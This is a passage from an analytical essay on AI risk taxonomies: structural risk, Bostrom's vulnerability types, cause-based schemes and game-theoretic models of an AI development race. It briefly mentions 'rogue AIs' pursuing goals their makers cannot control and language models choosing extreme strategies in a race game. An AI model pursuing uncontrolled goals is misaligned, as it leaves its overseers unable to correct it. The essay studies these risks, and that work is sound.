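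How much one actor matters depends heavily on how many there are. Suppose *n* developers each have the same independent chance of causing a disaster, and the chance that at least one of them does is *R*. If one developer becomes perfectly safe, the remaining risk is

$$R' = 1 - (1 - R)^{(n-1)/n}$$

Let *R* be 20 per cent. With two developers, one developer's decision cuts the risk by nearly half, to 10.6 per cent. With ten developers it cuts the risk only to 18.2 per cent, and with a hundred to 19.8 per cent. The test's result is therefore a matter of degree. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because developers respond to one another. A careful developer might ease the pressure on its rivals, or it might lose its lead to a more reckless one.

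The calculation fits Bostrom's remark that one actor's caution may not help much with Type-2a and would do almost nothing for Type-2b, which usually involves far more actors. But he says that one actor's caution would also do almost nothing for Type-1. If hundreds of people would each bomb a city, dissuading one of them hardly helps. With Type-0, a cautious pivotal actor could prevent the disaster, but only if less careful actors didn't then rush to use the same technology.

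The single-actor test therefore can't distinguish Type-2 from Type-1. A risk might remain after any one person changes their mind because nearly everyone has an incentive to act harmfully, or because so many people have the means of destruction that a few of them will want to use them. An analyst who relies only on the test might call both risks structural and propose the same remedy, but changing ordinary people's incentives would do little to stop someone who wants mass death.

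The answer also depends on what kind of change the analyst imagines. Suppose two nuclear states each fear a first strike, and one secretly resolves never to strike first. The other is as frightened as before and may still attack. If it could see and trust the change, it would no longer have any reason to pre-empt, because *q* in the earlier strike calculation, the chance that its rival will attack, would be zero. Bostrom thinks it could be very helpful if even a few powerful states became more peace-loving, and that "safe first strike" would be much less alarming between countries that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do.

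This is awkward for the test, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe use nuclear instability as a leading example of structural risk, and a visible change by one of two rivals could remove most of the danger. It is probably best to keep the test but specify who changes, whether they change their caution or their aims, and who would know about it. For example, "one laboratory delays its release by six months without telling anyone" is specific enough for two people to discuss, while "one actor behaves better" is too vague.

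Shah and colleagues summarise structural risks as cases where no single agent is at fault. But a company that knowingly releases an unsafe model because it expects its rivals to do the same deserves blame, even if its restraint would barely have lowered the risk. Rohin Shah, the paper's lead author, had earlier raised the issue in a comment on *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), a blog post by the AI researcher David Krueger. Shah felt that "structural" suggested no particular person or organisation had been in the wrong. Krueger conceded that this might be a rhetorical reason to avoid the word, but worried that without it people would conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful. Both concerns are reasonable, and an analyst can address them by judging responsibility separately from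 the single-actor test.

### A category or a way of looking

So far, "structural" has been a label for some risks and not others. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argue that the word was mainly meant to describe a perspective, which an analyst can apply to any risk, including one that also involves malice or incompetence. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, or how much priority "structural risk" should get. They would instead ask how important structural causes are to a particular risk, and how much changing the actors' incentives would reduce it.

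Krueger writes that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Taken literally, this claim requires a boundary between structural risks and other risks, because otherwise we can't measure what share is structural. A more charitable reading is that structural causes play a large part in most of the routes to catastrophe he considers likely, which is compatible with Clarke and Whittlestone's approach.

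Their approach also makes the calculation about developers more useful. With ten developers and a total risk of 20 per cent, making one of them perfectly safe lowered the risk to 18.2 per cent. A rule that halved every developer's chance of disaster would lower it to about 10.5 per cent. An analyst can compare these figures to see how much more the risk falls from changing the situation than from changing one participant, without deciding whether the risk is "really" structural.

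Clarke and Whittlestone do see a use for two overlapping groups, which broadly follow Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions. One is AI risks with structural causes. For example, researchers may publish a powerful language model for the prestige, and propagandists may then use it to produce misinformation. This is misuse, but the researchers' incentives made it easier. The group also includes scenarios in which competent people with no bad intentions hand more and more control to AI systems because they can't stay competitive otherwise.

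The other group consists of risks that AI partly causes but that hardly look like AI risks. For instance, AI might speed up dangerous biotechnology, which then reaches people who want to do damage. It might make misinformation so easy to produce that societies struggle to coordinate in a crisis. Both examples involve some malice, but others in the group, such as the growth of monopolies, need neither malice nor incompetence.

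In a footnote, Clarke and Whittlestone still allow someone to define structural risks as those where structural causes are especially important, as long as they say so and accept that the boundary will be vague. In a later comment, Clarke was less keen on sorting risks at all. Things may go wrong because of malicious intent, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of all three. One could label each case by the cause that is "mostly" responsible, but Clarke found it unclear what "mostly" meant and thought the exercise largely unnecessary.

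How much each cause contributes to a risk would be hard to measure. If an engineer ignores a warning because a manager wants an early launch, there is no obvious way to say that incompetence was 40 per cent of the cause and incentives 60 per cent. But an organisation that has to assign each risk to a team needs some rule, and it can't choose a team by calling the cause a "complicated mixture". The single-actor test is more practical because it depends on what would happen after a specific change, which people can at least estimate.

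Other definitions would classify some cases differently. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023) defines structural harm as harm that occurs when the system works as intended and its operator isn't trying to cause harm. This definition mainly rules out malfunction and intent to harm, so a rushed release that led to a malfunction would count as an accident, however strong the competitive pressure behind it. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) traces structural risks to interactions among the parts of a system, including the rules that shape people's incentives, so the same release could well count as structural.

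*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale harms to society from AI, uses "Type 1" for cases where no single institution is primarily responsible for creating the problematic technology. This is easy to confuse with Bostrom's Type-1, where a few people with very unusual motives do the damage. TASRA's category is much closer to structural risk, but it isn't the same, because one company might be solely responsible for inventing a technology that a thousand others then feel compelled to use.

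Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, tries to divide structural risk more finely. "Antecedent structural causes" are norms and pressures that exist before the AI system does its damage. One example is software developers' custom of publishing their work, which could give hostile states or criminals a powerful model whose safeguards they can remove. "Antecedent AI system causes" begin with the technology, as when recommendation algorithms on social media gradually shift what people believe. Kilian adds "deleterious feedback loops", in which causes strengthen each other. For example, companies hurry to stay ahead of competitors, and governments invest more out of concern for national security, which makes the companies hurry even more.

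Including feedback loops is useful because they can make a manageable problem serious. But people using the scheme would probably often disagree about which class a risk belongs to. Kilian's example of antecedent structural causes is a race that leads a competitor to release an unsafe model prematurely, but race dynamics are also the main example of feedback loops. Kilian also writes that all structural risks involve complex feedback loops, which makes it hard to tell which structural risks the third class excludes.

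The same difficulty affects trust, power and incentives, the forces that Kilian identifies behind structural risk. They operate at levels from individuals to the whole world. When market pressure leads a company to bypass safety standards, Kilian classifies the case under trust, though many readers would have chosen incentives. Kilian acknowledges that deciding which cause came first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem, and accepts that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective. The scheme works better as a checklist. For example, an analyst can use it to remember to examine trust between rivals, which affects how strongly they fear a first strike but is not a separate element in Bostrom's definitions.

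For most purposes, the sensible compromise is to examine every risk from the structural perspective but call a risk structural only if it passes a clearly stated single-actor test. The boundary will still be fuzzy, but an explicit test will show readers where they disagree.

### Comparing the two sets

No published work appears to compare Bostrom's types with structural risk directly. This is a little surprising, because Bostrom and Dafoe, who wrote about these ideas, both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Bostrom thanks Dafoe for comments. Bostrom also traces humanity's exposure to two "structural properties" of the present world order, its limited preventive policing and its limited global governance. But he uses the phrase to describe the background to all his vulnerabilities, including those that depend on malicious individuals, rather than to name a type.

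The nearest existing comparisons draw other distinctions, so the comparison below relies on the definitions of structural risk and Type-2 vulnerabilities. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts catastrophes caused by an abrupt, decisive event with those that accumulate through smaller, connected disruptions. The two differ mainly in pace. A structural risk could take either form, whereas Type-2b damage accumulates by definition.

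Severity is the easiest difference to apply. Zwetsloot and Dafoe set no minimum level of harm for structural risks, and their examples range from lost privacy to nuclear war. A Type-2 vulnerability must meet Bostrom's devastation threshold. Even the First World War fell far below that threshold, so the railways of 1914 could be a structural cause of the war without being a Type-2 vulnerability.

A subtler difference is that Type-2 requires ordinary motives to favour the damaging act, while structural risk can also come from uncertainty, misperception or tight coupling. Tight coupling means that parts of a system affect each other so quickly or rigidly that nobody can stop a failure from spreading. Clarke and Whittlestone define structural factors simply as incentives, which brings structural risk closer to Type-2 but leaves out part of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look for.

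AI could increase uncertainty between states. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current methods of assessing its abilities are imprecise. Two rivals might therefore judge the balance of power differently and go to war, each believing it has a good chance of winning. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had compromised it.

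In the first of these cases, each government mistakenly believes it will gain by fighting, which gives it an incentive to fight. Bostrom seems willing to count such beliefs as part of a Type-2a vulnerability. In his "safe first strike" scenario, he notes that the attacker would survive relatively unscathed, or might at least have believed that it would. In the cyberattack case, by contrast, the state may refuse to back down because it doesn't know the truth, and causing destruction never looks attractive to it.

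Tight coupling needs a similar check. If forty countries link their air defences and the links turn out to spread false alarms, the failure doesn't depend on anyone's incentive to do harm. But if the countries linked them in a hurry because each feared being slower than its neighbours, an incentive contributed indirectly, and Type-2a may fit. If they would have built the same network even with perfect coordination, because they all wrongly thought it was safe, the vulnerability is Type-0.

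Definitions of structural risk also differ on whether it includes deliberate harm. Type-2a includes first strikes, which are deliberate acts of mass destruction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would also look at the pressures behind the order to strike, and they allow that outcomes with structural causes may be malicious too. Under the narrower definition in *AI Systems of Concern*, an operator who used AI to carry out the strike would be seeking to cause harm, so the case would count as misuse. Describing structural risks as "unintended" implies something like this narrower definition.

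The following cases are invented. The second column applies the single-actor test, with the actor becoming more careful or better intentioned in private.

| Case | Structural? | Type-2? |
|---|---|---|
| Five states each have a weapon that could kill two billion people, and each thinks it will survive only by striking first. | Yes: if one holds back, four remain. | Yes, Type-2a. |
| A home generator saves money but slowly poisons farmland. If half of all households use it, famine kills two billion people. | Yes: one household makes no visible difference. | Yes, Type-2b. |
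| Shops track their customers ever more closely, because any shop that stops loses sales. | Yes: the other shops carry on. | No: the harm is far below the threshold. |
| Forty countries agree to link their automatic air defences, wrongly thinking this is safe. A false alarm spreads through the network and starts a war that kills two billion people. | Yes: the other 39 would still be linked. | No: better coordination would not have stopped them, so it is Type-0. |
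| Dozens of free AI models make it easy to design a plague, and a few hundred users want to kill as many people as possible. | Yes: if one user relents, many remain. | No: the motive is rare, so it is Type-1. |
| One government alone has a weapon that could kill two billion people abroad, and using it would win the country valuable land. | No: a better-intentioned government would remove most of the danger. | Yes, Type-2a. |
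| A technician enters the wrong setting, and an AI system shuts down one power station. | No: a more careful technician would prevent it. | No. |
| A fraudster clones a bank manager's voice to empty one customer's account. | No: the fraud depends on one person. | No. |

The case of the lone government is the most debatable. Under the single-actor test, the risk isn't structural, because everything depends on one decision-maker. But the temptation comes partly from the position, so a country that replaces its leader every few years could have several peaceful governments in a row and still face the same danger at the next election. The leader's character may matter most over a single term, but over fifty years the incentive probably matters more, and the risk begins to look structural. An analyst who applies the single-actor test should therefore state the period it covers, just as a Type-2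 label needs a date or a level of technology.

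## Sorting the same risks by cause

To apply Bostrom's types or the single-actor test, an analyst has to estimate what people would do in circumstances that may never arise. An analyst who sorts by cause can often start with an event that has already happened. Investigators can read a vehicle's logs, question its engineers and test the part that failed. They can also compare many events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes work by Li and colleagues, who sorted 499 publicly reported AI incidents by the type of harm, how it came about and who suffered it. No Type-2 vulnerability has ended in devastation, so nobody could compile a similar record of such cases.

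### The case for causes

Courts also need to identify causes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how Ford, facing growing competition from foreign carmakers in the 1960s, set out to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months. The fuel tank was near the rear bumper and could explode in a rear collision. People died, and a jury found Ford liable without having to decide how much foreign competition had contributed.

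Liability also changes incentives. If a company expects to pay for the deaths that a rushed design causes, it has less to gain by rushing, so court findings about causes can shrink a risk externality. But this works only if the harm is small enough for a court to deal with afterwards. After an event that killed 15 per cent of humanity, there might be no court to award damages or company able to pay them.

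Knowing the cause also helps people decide what to fix. A commenter on *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, zeshen, compared three ways guns kill people. Better safety protocols might stop someone from mistaking a real gun for a prop. School shootings call for better laws and security, and deaths in war call for better international relations. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike guns, but the point about remedies doesn't depend on the two being similar.

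*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies similar reasoning to extreme risks. It separates misaligned AI, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment because these may have different causes and need different safeguards. For example, when someone misuses an AI system, the system may work exactly as intended, so making it more reliable wouldn't help.

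Some disasters also happen when nobody is racing, and looking only for competitors would do little to explain them. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the space race had largely faded by January 1986, when the Challenger space shuttle exploded. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster followed three months later, after a poorly prepared night shift mishandled a safety test at a state-run plant.

Another of their examples is less convincing. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the laboratory was under no significant competitive pressure, which may explain why they blame procedures and poor maintenance. But Cold War rivalry with the West was probably part of the reason the laboratory was handling anthrax.

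A much worse leak would also expose a gap in Bostrom's types. Suppose one killed two billion people, but officials had estimated the odds correctly and even a well-coordinated world would have accepted them for the sake of the research. The leak wouldn't be Type-1, because nobody wanted mass death, or Type-2, because coordination didn't fail, or Type-0, because nobody was wrong about the danger. Someone sorting by cause would still classify it as an accident and ask about the maintenance.

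### How the main schemes sort

Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic AI risks into four sources, each with its own kind of cause:

- Malicious use has an intentional cause: someone wants to do harm.
- An AI race has an environmental or structural cause: competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them.
- Organisational risks have an accidental cause: complicated systems and weak safety practices lead to disasters.
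- Rogue AIs have an internal cause: the system itself pursues goals that its makers cannot control.

The proposed remedies differ by source. For example, restricting access to the most dangerous models is meant to reduce malicious use, while regulation and international coordination are meant to slow an AI race. Audits and better information security address organisational risks, and technical research addresses rogue AIs.

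This scheme classifies risks by cause, but it also accounts for incentives. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely reason will be that nobody managed to stop these races through cooperation.

The boundary between races and organisational risks is hard to apply. Boeing was in a hurry to compete with Airbus and introduced new flight software with inadequate testing and pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss this case under races, but inadequate testing and training are also organisational failures, so another careful reader might well have put it under organisational risks.

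The fear that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere raises a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues use it to show why organisations need a strong safety culture. Bostrom's altered version, with a 1 per cent risk and a rival who might not wait, is Type-2a. A better safety culture might have led to more careful calculations, but it wouldn't have removed the fear of a German bomb.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort risks by who or what is mainly responsible, to find where intervention would work best. Their categories are misuse by people, misalignment of AI systems, and systemic risks that emerge as AI becomes part of society. They treat race dynamics, accidents, corporate indifference and failures of collective action separately, as "risk amplifiers" that make every kind of risk more likely and more severe. They therefore don't have to choose between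 a race and the harm it leads to when they classify a risk.

This arrangement reflects how competition can worsen almost any risk. A company rushing to beat its competitors may neglect both its defences against misuse and its research on alignment. The disadvantage is that if an organisation sets up one team for each of the three categories, no team is responsible for addressing competition.

#### The MIT coding

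The AI Risk Repository has the most detailed coding. Slattery and colleagues classify each risk by entity (who or what caused it), intent (whether the outcome was intentional) and timing (whether the risk occurred before or after deployment). Each of the three can also be coded as "Other".

In the March 2026 version, Slattery and colleagues coded 1,480 of their 1,725 risks in this way. They chose "Other" for about a fifth of the coded risks on entity, 30 per cent on intent and 25 per cent on timing. They chose "Other" on all three for 8 per cent, or roughly 120 risks. Adding up the combinations they report suggests that only about half of the coded risks received a definite answer on all three.

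Much of the "Other" category results from vague writing about AI risk, so it is a smaller problem for cause-based sorting than it looks. The coders followed the wording of the original documents and tried not to guess what was meant. For example, one document warned that the complex software toolchain behind language models "could bring threats", without saying whether people or AI systems would exploit it.

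But some of it probably reflects causes that the coding has no category for. The repository's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, defines "Other" on the entity question as "some other reason or ambiguous". A risk could get that label because its cause is market pressure or because the sentence describing it is unclear, and readers can't tell which from the label alone.

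The repository lists competition separately, as one of 24 subdomains. This subdomain, "competitive dynamics", covers developers or states that rush to develop and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Slattery and colleagues found it in 21 per cent of the documents, but it accounts for only 1 per cent of the risks.

This placement is a little odd because competition between developers is more like an origin of risk than a harm. The list of domains is supposed to describe the resulting hazards and harms, while the coding of entity, intent and timing is supposed to describe where a risk comes from. Competition is also likely to contribute to risks listed elsewhere, such as unreliable systems, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository doesn't capture interactions between risks. The 1 per cent figure therefore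 shows how often documents list competition as a risk of its own, and is a poor measure of how much of the total danger it causes.

#### Sorting by accountability

In *TASRA*, the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell ask whose actions led to a harm, and whether those people were united and acted deliberately. They begin with any harm that AI causes on the scale of a whole society, and then go through five questions:

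1. Is a unified group, such as a company or a military, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the impact was bigger than expected.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, the impact was worse than expected.
4. Did they intend harm? If not, this is willful indifference.
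5. Were they acting for a state? The answer separates state from criminal weaponisation.

Their example of diffuse responsibility is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes.

Critch and Russell borrowed the method from safety engineers, who draw trees of yes-or-no questions so that every possible failure falls into some category. They admit that a scheme can cover every case without being useful. For example, sorting disasters by whether the day of the month was a prime number would cover them all. They chose accountability because it is closely tied to where new risks might come from and which policies might work.

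Incentives appear mainly in the category of willful indifference, where a company or other creator knows that its technology may do widespread harm but allows it as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence. Critch and Russell tell a story about a company that learns from automated testing that it can win more users by making them create problems for one another. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy.

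### Does "accident" hide negligence?

A category for known but unwanted harm is also relevant to Krueger's objection to cause-based labels. Krueger argues that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable when it may have been an obvious risk that people didn't take seriously enough, so the label seems to excuse the people who built and released the technology. "Misuse" is no better, because it suggests a villain who wanted the disaster. Krueger's explanation is that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. This is close to Type-2a with probabilistic harm, at least when those people are powerful enough.

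Rohin Shah replied that people do assign blame for accidents, as they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. When a company releases a product, Shah thought, the word "accident" naturally leads people to ask why nobody dealt with the problem. But he agreed with Krueger that the word suggests a lack of blame in situations that don't involve releasing a technology or product.

Other commenters offered evidence on both sides. Olivier Coutu wrote that people who work in road safety are giving up the word "accident", and thought this was because it suggests that nobody should be blamed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, a partial nuclear meltdown in 1979, assigned plenty of blame. Usage varies, so neither side can settle the matter by appealing to the word's true meaning.

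Replacing the word "accident" could also backfire. When someone proposed "recklessness", Rob Bensinger replied that researchers who don't feel reckless at work might conclude the warning isn't about them. A simpler solution is to keep "accident" but say who knew about the danger beforehand and what they did about it.

Krueger later clarified that the main problem was treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities, rather than the words themselves. This is a stronger objection because it concerns which risks the scheme can cover. Byrnes, who had defended the word "accident", agreed. If two countries fought a war with very capable AI systems, and those systems did what their generals wanted but killed everyone in the crossfire, Byrnes would not necessarily call the result either an accident or misuse.

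However, this objection applies to schemes with two categories, not to sorting by cause. *TASRA* sorts by cause, and its "willful indifference" category covers the kind of knowing negligence that concerns Krueger, at least when the harm is large and one group is accountable.

The MIT coding has more trouble with negligence because it defines intent by what people expected, not by what they wanted. If a factory's owners know that its waste will poison a river, the poisoning is an expected outcome of pursuing profit, so it counts as "intentional" even if they regret it. A company that accepts a 1 per cent chance of disaster is harder to code, because it knows the disaster could happen but expects it won't.

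### The Uber crash in each scheme

The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 shows how much these differences matter. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, commentators at first blamed the "incredibly brittle" vision systems of self-driving cars. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brakes to prevent the crash. But engineers had switched off emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects.

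The table shows where the crash would go in each scheme. Only Zwetsloot and Dafoe classified the crash themselves, so the other placements apply each scheme's published definitions.

| Scheme | Where the crash goes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse or accident | Accident | Nobody wanted to hurt anyone. |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Organisational risk or race | The pressure came from both inside and outside the company. |
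| Grey and Segerie | No main category fits well | Accidents, indifference and race dynamics are all amplifiers. |
| MIT coding | Human, unintentional, probably before deployment | Engineers switched off the braking, and Uber was still developing the car. |
| *TASRA* | Outside the scheme | One death is not a harm on the scale of a society. |
| Structural perspective | An accident with structural causes | Career and market pressures made the engineers accept more risk. |
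| Bostrom's types | None | The harm is more than a billion deaths below the threshold. |

Some of these answers are uncertain. In the MIT coding, the entity would have depended on when the coded document was written. A document written just after the crash might have blamed the car's vision, so the coders would have recorded an AI system as the cause, but from one written later in the investigation they would have recorded a human. The timing is also debatable, because Slattery and colleagues count a product as deployed only once end users, and not only developers, are using it. By that definition the car was not yet deployed, though it was already driving on public roads.

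If the same decision had caused harm across a whole society, Critch and Russell's questions would apply. Uber was a unified group and presumably expected self-driving cars to have a major impact, so the classification would depend on what it thought about the danger. The harm would be classed as worse than expected if managers believed the cars were safe enough without emergency braking, and as willful indifference if they knew the danger was substantial and carried on. The phrase "dangerous trade-offs with safety", which Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, suggests indifference, but it doesn't show how large the engineers thought the risk was.

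Saying that this crash had structural causes is clearer than calling it a structural risk. One engineer who insisted on leaving the brakes on might have prevented it, so it would fail the single-actor test. But that engineer might have been overruled, and other teams under the same pressure could have made similar choices.

These labels lead to different fixes. Someone who stopped at the first explanation would have improved the car's vision, which had already detected the victim. Someone who stopped at "human decision" might have ordered more training, which Slattery and colleagues suggest regulators could require for risks that humans cause. But lack of training wasn't why the engineers switched off the brakes. A rule against testing cars without working emergency brakes would have been more useful, because no company would have looked worse than its competitors for obeying it.

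### How far back to look

In the Uber case, investigators discovered the incentives by looking for the cause. They began with the car, found that someone had switched off its brakes, and then asked why. An analyst who had started with incentives could have guessed that competition would make someone cut corners, but probably not that they would disable the brakes.

Sorting by cause is hard to separate cleanly from sorting by incentive, because an incentive is one kind of cause. A cause-based scheme can include incentives, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with races. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's criticism of the misuse and accident labels therefore applies to any scheme that considers only the last step before the harm, but not to one that also considers the pressures behind that step.

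A causal chain has no natural beginning, so one can keep tracing it back. The engineers feared that the car would look bad, partly because the chief executive had doubts about the unit and partly because its market prospects were poor. One could also ask why Uber had entered that market. The further back a cause is, the more crashes it could help explain, but the harder it is to prove that it made a difference to this one or to hold anyone liable for it.

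An investigator can reasonably stop tracing causes back at the earliest step that someone has the power to change, provided the change would probably have made a difference. For the Uber crash, this might be the lack of a rule about emergency braking. A useful record would include both that step and the last one before the crash, so that engineers know what failed and regulators know why a competent team allowed it to fail.

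Nobody can work backwards in this way from a catastrophe that hasn't happened. An analyst can still list possible causes, but has to imagine both the failure and the reasons people might have for letting it happen. It is often easier to start by asking who would gain from taking the risk.

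## Classifying the race to build advanced AI

Bostrom classifies the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in a single footnote to the version of "Castle Bravissimo" in which the leaders of the Manhattan Project know about a 1 per cent risk and might test the bomb anyway. He suggests that, in unfavourable circumstances, a leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a developer willing to take greater risks. This would be a real case of Type-2a, where the harm is a risk to civilisation.

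The claim depends on how close a developer's rivals are and how careful they are. A developer with a two-year lead could finish its safety work and still launch first, and one whose closest rival was more careful couldn't say it was launching early to keep a reckless competitor out.

Launching early may even be the less dangerous of the leader's two options. Suppose the leader's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the runner-up would launch one with a 30 per cent chance. The leader then reduces the danger by going first. But if each could trust the other to wait until the risk was 1 per cent, both would presumably prefer to wait. Their failure to coordinate adds the other 9 percentage points of risk, so the case is still Type-2, even if launching first is less dangerous than letting the runner-up do so.

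### A model of the race

Bostrom's footnote cites a model that he helped to build. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model works like this:

- Each team has a random capability *c*, and every value between 0 and *μ* is equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
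- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals.

If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, describes capability as how quickly a firm could develop the technology without precautions. A small *μ* therefore means teams are close in capability and cutting corners can easily decide the race.

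Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and losing to a rival with the same safety level is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

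$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \min\left(1, \frac{\mu}{ne}\right)$$

When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses 1/5, and the chance rises to 80 per cent.

By their own standards, the teams do worse than if both had chosen total safety. With two teams, each has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance that its AI works, so its expected payoff is 0.25. With total safety, each would still have won half the time, but its expected payoff would have been 0.5. Well-coordinated teams would therefore not have chosen the lower safety level, which is what the definition of Type-2 requires.

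The race also passes the single-actor test. If one of the two teams secretly chose total safety while the other stayed at a safety level of 1/2, the careful team would win one time in eight, and the risk would fall from 50 to about 44 per cent. With five teams, a careful one would almost never win, and the risk would stay at 80 per cent. In the earlier calculation, making one of two independent developers perfectly safe nearly halved the risk. Caution helps much less in a race because only the winner's AI matters, and the careful team usually loses.

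#### When the teams know more

Armstrong and his co-authors found that the race is always safest when teams lack information. The table applies their formulas with *e* = 1. Raising *μ* from 1 to 4 makes ability matter more and corner-cutting matter less.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *μ* = 1 | 5 teams, *μ* = 1 | 2 teams, *μ* = 4 | 5 teams, *μ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
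| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When all capabilities are public, the risk depends on the gap between the top two teams, *Δ*. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than *Δ* below the leader's, which stops being worthwhile once the leader lowers its own safety level to *Δ*/*e*. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster, while a leader that is 1 ahead takes every precaution. The footnote's "unfavourable circumstances" could therefore be just a narrow lead.

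Less enmity always reduces the risk. With two teams and *μ* = 1, halving enmity (*e*) lowers the risk from 50 per cent to zero if no team knows any capabilities, including its own. After the same change, the risk is still 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if all capabilities are public. Public knowledge can therefore be safer than private knowledge when rivals are on fairly good terms, though both are riskier than no knowledge. More teams usually increase the risk, but when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, an extra team can slightly reduce the risk by making a weak, reckless winner less likely.

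These percentages aren't forecasts. No one has measured *μ* or *e* for real AI companies, and the model leaves out everyone outside the teams, who would bear most of the risk from a real developer. It also assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is, but real developers don't know this.

### How people behave in a race

Researchers have started to test whether people respond to a race as such models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online and had each play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds,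 and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied shared the prize.

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development. For a player who chose it in every round, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version.

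Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Participants didn't play significantly more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. Their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10 per cent version later.

Among the other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the clearest was that people responded to their rivals. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. People whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

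The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose safe development in a round, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development. But this result was statistically significant only in the analysis that accounted for players' first choices, and only barely (p = 0.048). The estimates don't show the same pattern among players who had just made an unsafe choice. All these findings are exploratory, and the researchers warn against reading them as cause and effect, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

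The experiment also provides little evidence about risk externalities. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, not the rival, whereas most of the potential victims in the race Bostrom describes are outside the competition. The experiment can't show whether people would take more risks if others bore the harm, or fewer because they felt guilty about it. Every player also had a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. It does suggest that one developer's recklessness could spread to another, as the model assumes it does when teams undercut each other.

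*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had leading language models play the same race and found that they used more extreme strategies than people did. If companies let AI systems make such decisions, experiments with human players would become a poorer guide to what companies would do.

### What experts expect and what companies do

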